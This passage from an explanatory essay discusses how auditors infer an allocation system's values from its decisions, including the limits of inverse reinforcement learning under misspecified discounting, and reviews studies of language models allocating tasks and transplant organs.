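An auditor who ignores passed-over patients' chances of getting another organ can infer a preference that doesn't exist. In the earlier heart example, an AB patient who is passed over has an 80% chance of getting another equally good heart, and an O patient has a 50% chance. Suppose the allocator counts every life-year equally, and a heart would give the AB patient 10 years and the O patient g years. Choosing the O patient gives an average of g + 8 life-years across both patients, and choosing the AB patient gives 10 + 0.5g, so the allocator chooses the O patient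 whenever g is above 4.

Over many such decisions, the auditor will see the choice switch at four years. If the auditor thinks the policy is myopic, the natural conclusion is that one year for an O patient counts as much as 2.5 years for an AB patient. An auditor who knows that the policy looks ahead still needs the right odds:

| What the auditor assumes | Implied weight of an O patient (AB = 1) |
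|---|---|
| The policy is myopic | 2.5 |
| AB patients have a 70% chance of another heart | 1.5 |
| AB patients have an 80% chance (correct) | 1 |
| AB patients have a 90% chance | 0.5 |

An error of ten percentage points is enough to create a preference in either direction.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the problem is general. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behavior to infer its goals, in the form of a reward function that gives the payoff of each step. The observer has to assume how the agent turns rewards into decisions, including how much it discounts later rewards and how its actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all possible policies in the same order as the true rewards, to 1, where they rank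 them in the reverse order. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about either the discount rate or the effects of actions, standard methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about what two unrelated reward functions would have.

Many different reward functions lead to the same behavior. Suppose an agent can take 7 now, or take nothing now and 10 one step later. It discounts each step by 20%, so the later reward is worth 8 and the agent waits. An observer who assumes a 10% discount could explain this choice with rewards of 0 and then 10. But rewards of −90 and then 110 fit equally well, since −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9, which is more than 7. At the agent's real discount rate, those rewards would be worth −90 + 0.8 × 110 = −2, and the agent would have taken the 7. A smaller error in the discount rate can cause the same reversal if the rewards are more extreme.

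These theorems describe the worst case, and an auditor can often rule out such strange rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. If the auditor knows that a score consists of a few weights on known attributes, far fewer explanations fit the log. The heart example has only one unknown weight, which limits the error, but the error can still reverse the apparent preference.

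More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both an agent's rewards and how it makes decisions from a single set of behavior, even by choosing the simplest explanation. But with software, the auditor can ask for the code, the benefit horizon and the potentials. An auditor without the code may still be able to test the system. On a ranked list, the auditor can enter the same two patients repeatedly while changing who else is waiting. If their order changes, the score depends on more than those two patients. If it doesn't, the system might still be using fixed potentials, such as one for each blood type.

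Even published potentials may not be enough to identify a system's values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a policy that balances six objectives, one of which is total life-years. The policy's potentials include a correction for the other five. An auditor who subtracted those potentials as if they were only forecasts would also remove part of the system's values.

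### Language models as allocators

No one publishes the weights a language model gives to different people's interests, so they have to be inferred from its answers. Most tests ask about a single decision. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead had 20 models allocate tasks over about 100 rounds. The recipients were 12 smaller language models of differing ability, and the study treated each task as a job opportunity that benefits its recipient. It measured efficiency as correct answers relative to cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so an equality score of 1 means that every recipient got the same number of tasks. The combined score is the product of the two.

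| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

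Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, sacrificing equality for total output. The table only partly supports this. The models distributed tasks much less equally than random choice did, but a simple rule that pursued efficiency got nearly twice the output of the most efficient model. GPT-5-High also did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, so its result can't reflect a different trade-off between the two goals. Poor allocation better explains much of the inequality. Shi and colleagues found that several models with strong general ability relied too much on each recipient's initial rating and too little on actual performance.

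The test also kept only the three most recent turns in a model's input at each step, so a model might have known that shares were unequal without knowing who had missed out. A model with a full record might allocate differently. Recipients never left or became harder to help, as they can on a waiting list, so the test is weak evidence of how a model would manage one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

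The apparent values also changed with the instructions. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.23 and lowered its efficiency by 17.9. An audit of a language model therefore applies only to the model, instructions and settings tested, and the log has to include all three.

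Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, tested three models on real American kidney data, one kidney at a time. In one case, all three models ranked the two type AB candidates last among 15 for a type A kidney. The other candidates had type A blood and were compatible with fewer kidneys, so the models seem to have favored people with fewer chances of a match, much as a potential would. Someone who saw only the ranking might infer a bias against type AB.

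The models also misjudged which patients could receive a kidney. Even with the criteria in its instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved only half of the suitable pairs, though every pair it approved was suitable. If a hospital used such a model both to screen and to rank patients, its screening errors could look like a preference in the final allocation.

Other one-off tests show further differences between models and people. Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely choose to flip a coin between two patients, even when the instructions allow it, although fine-tuning on a few human examples often helps. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, while tolerating large inequality. People often care more that each person values their own share as much as others value theirs.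 In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a model gives each of two patients a probability of getting a treatment slot, then receives another fact, such as that one patient is a caregiver. This tests how a model revises one decision, but it includes no later patients.

One-off answers don't show how a model would treat a patient it has already passed over ten times. It might give that patient priority for having waited, or apply the same preference an eleventh time. A model that slightly favors younger patients and never chooses at random could decide every close case in their favor, and older patients would then accumulate in the pool. One-off answers also don't show whether the model would save a scarce organ for a patient who can use no other.

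A better test would run the language model in a simulator where patients arrive, get sicker and leave, and run an ordinary scoring rule with known weights on the same arrivals. The auditor could then use the same procedure to infer weights from each log. If the procedure can't recover the scoring rule's known weights, there is no reason to trust the weights it infers for the language model.
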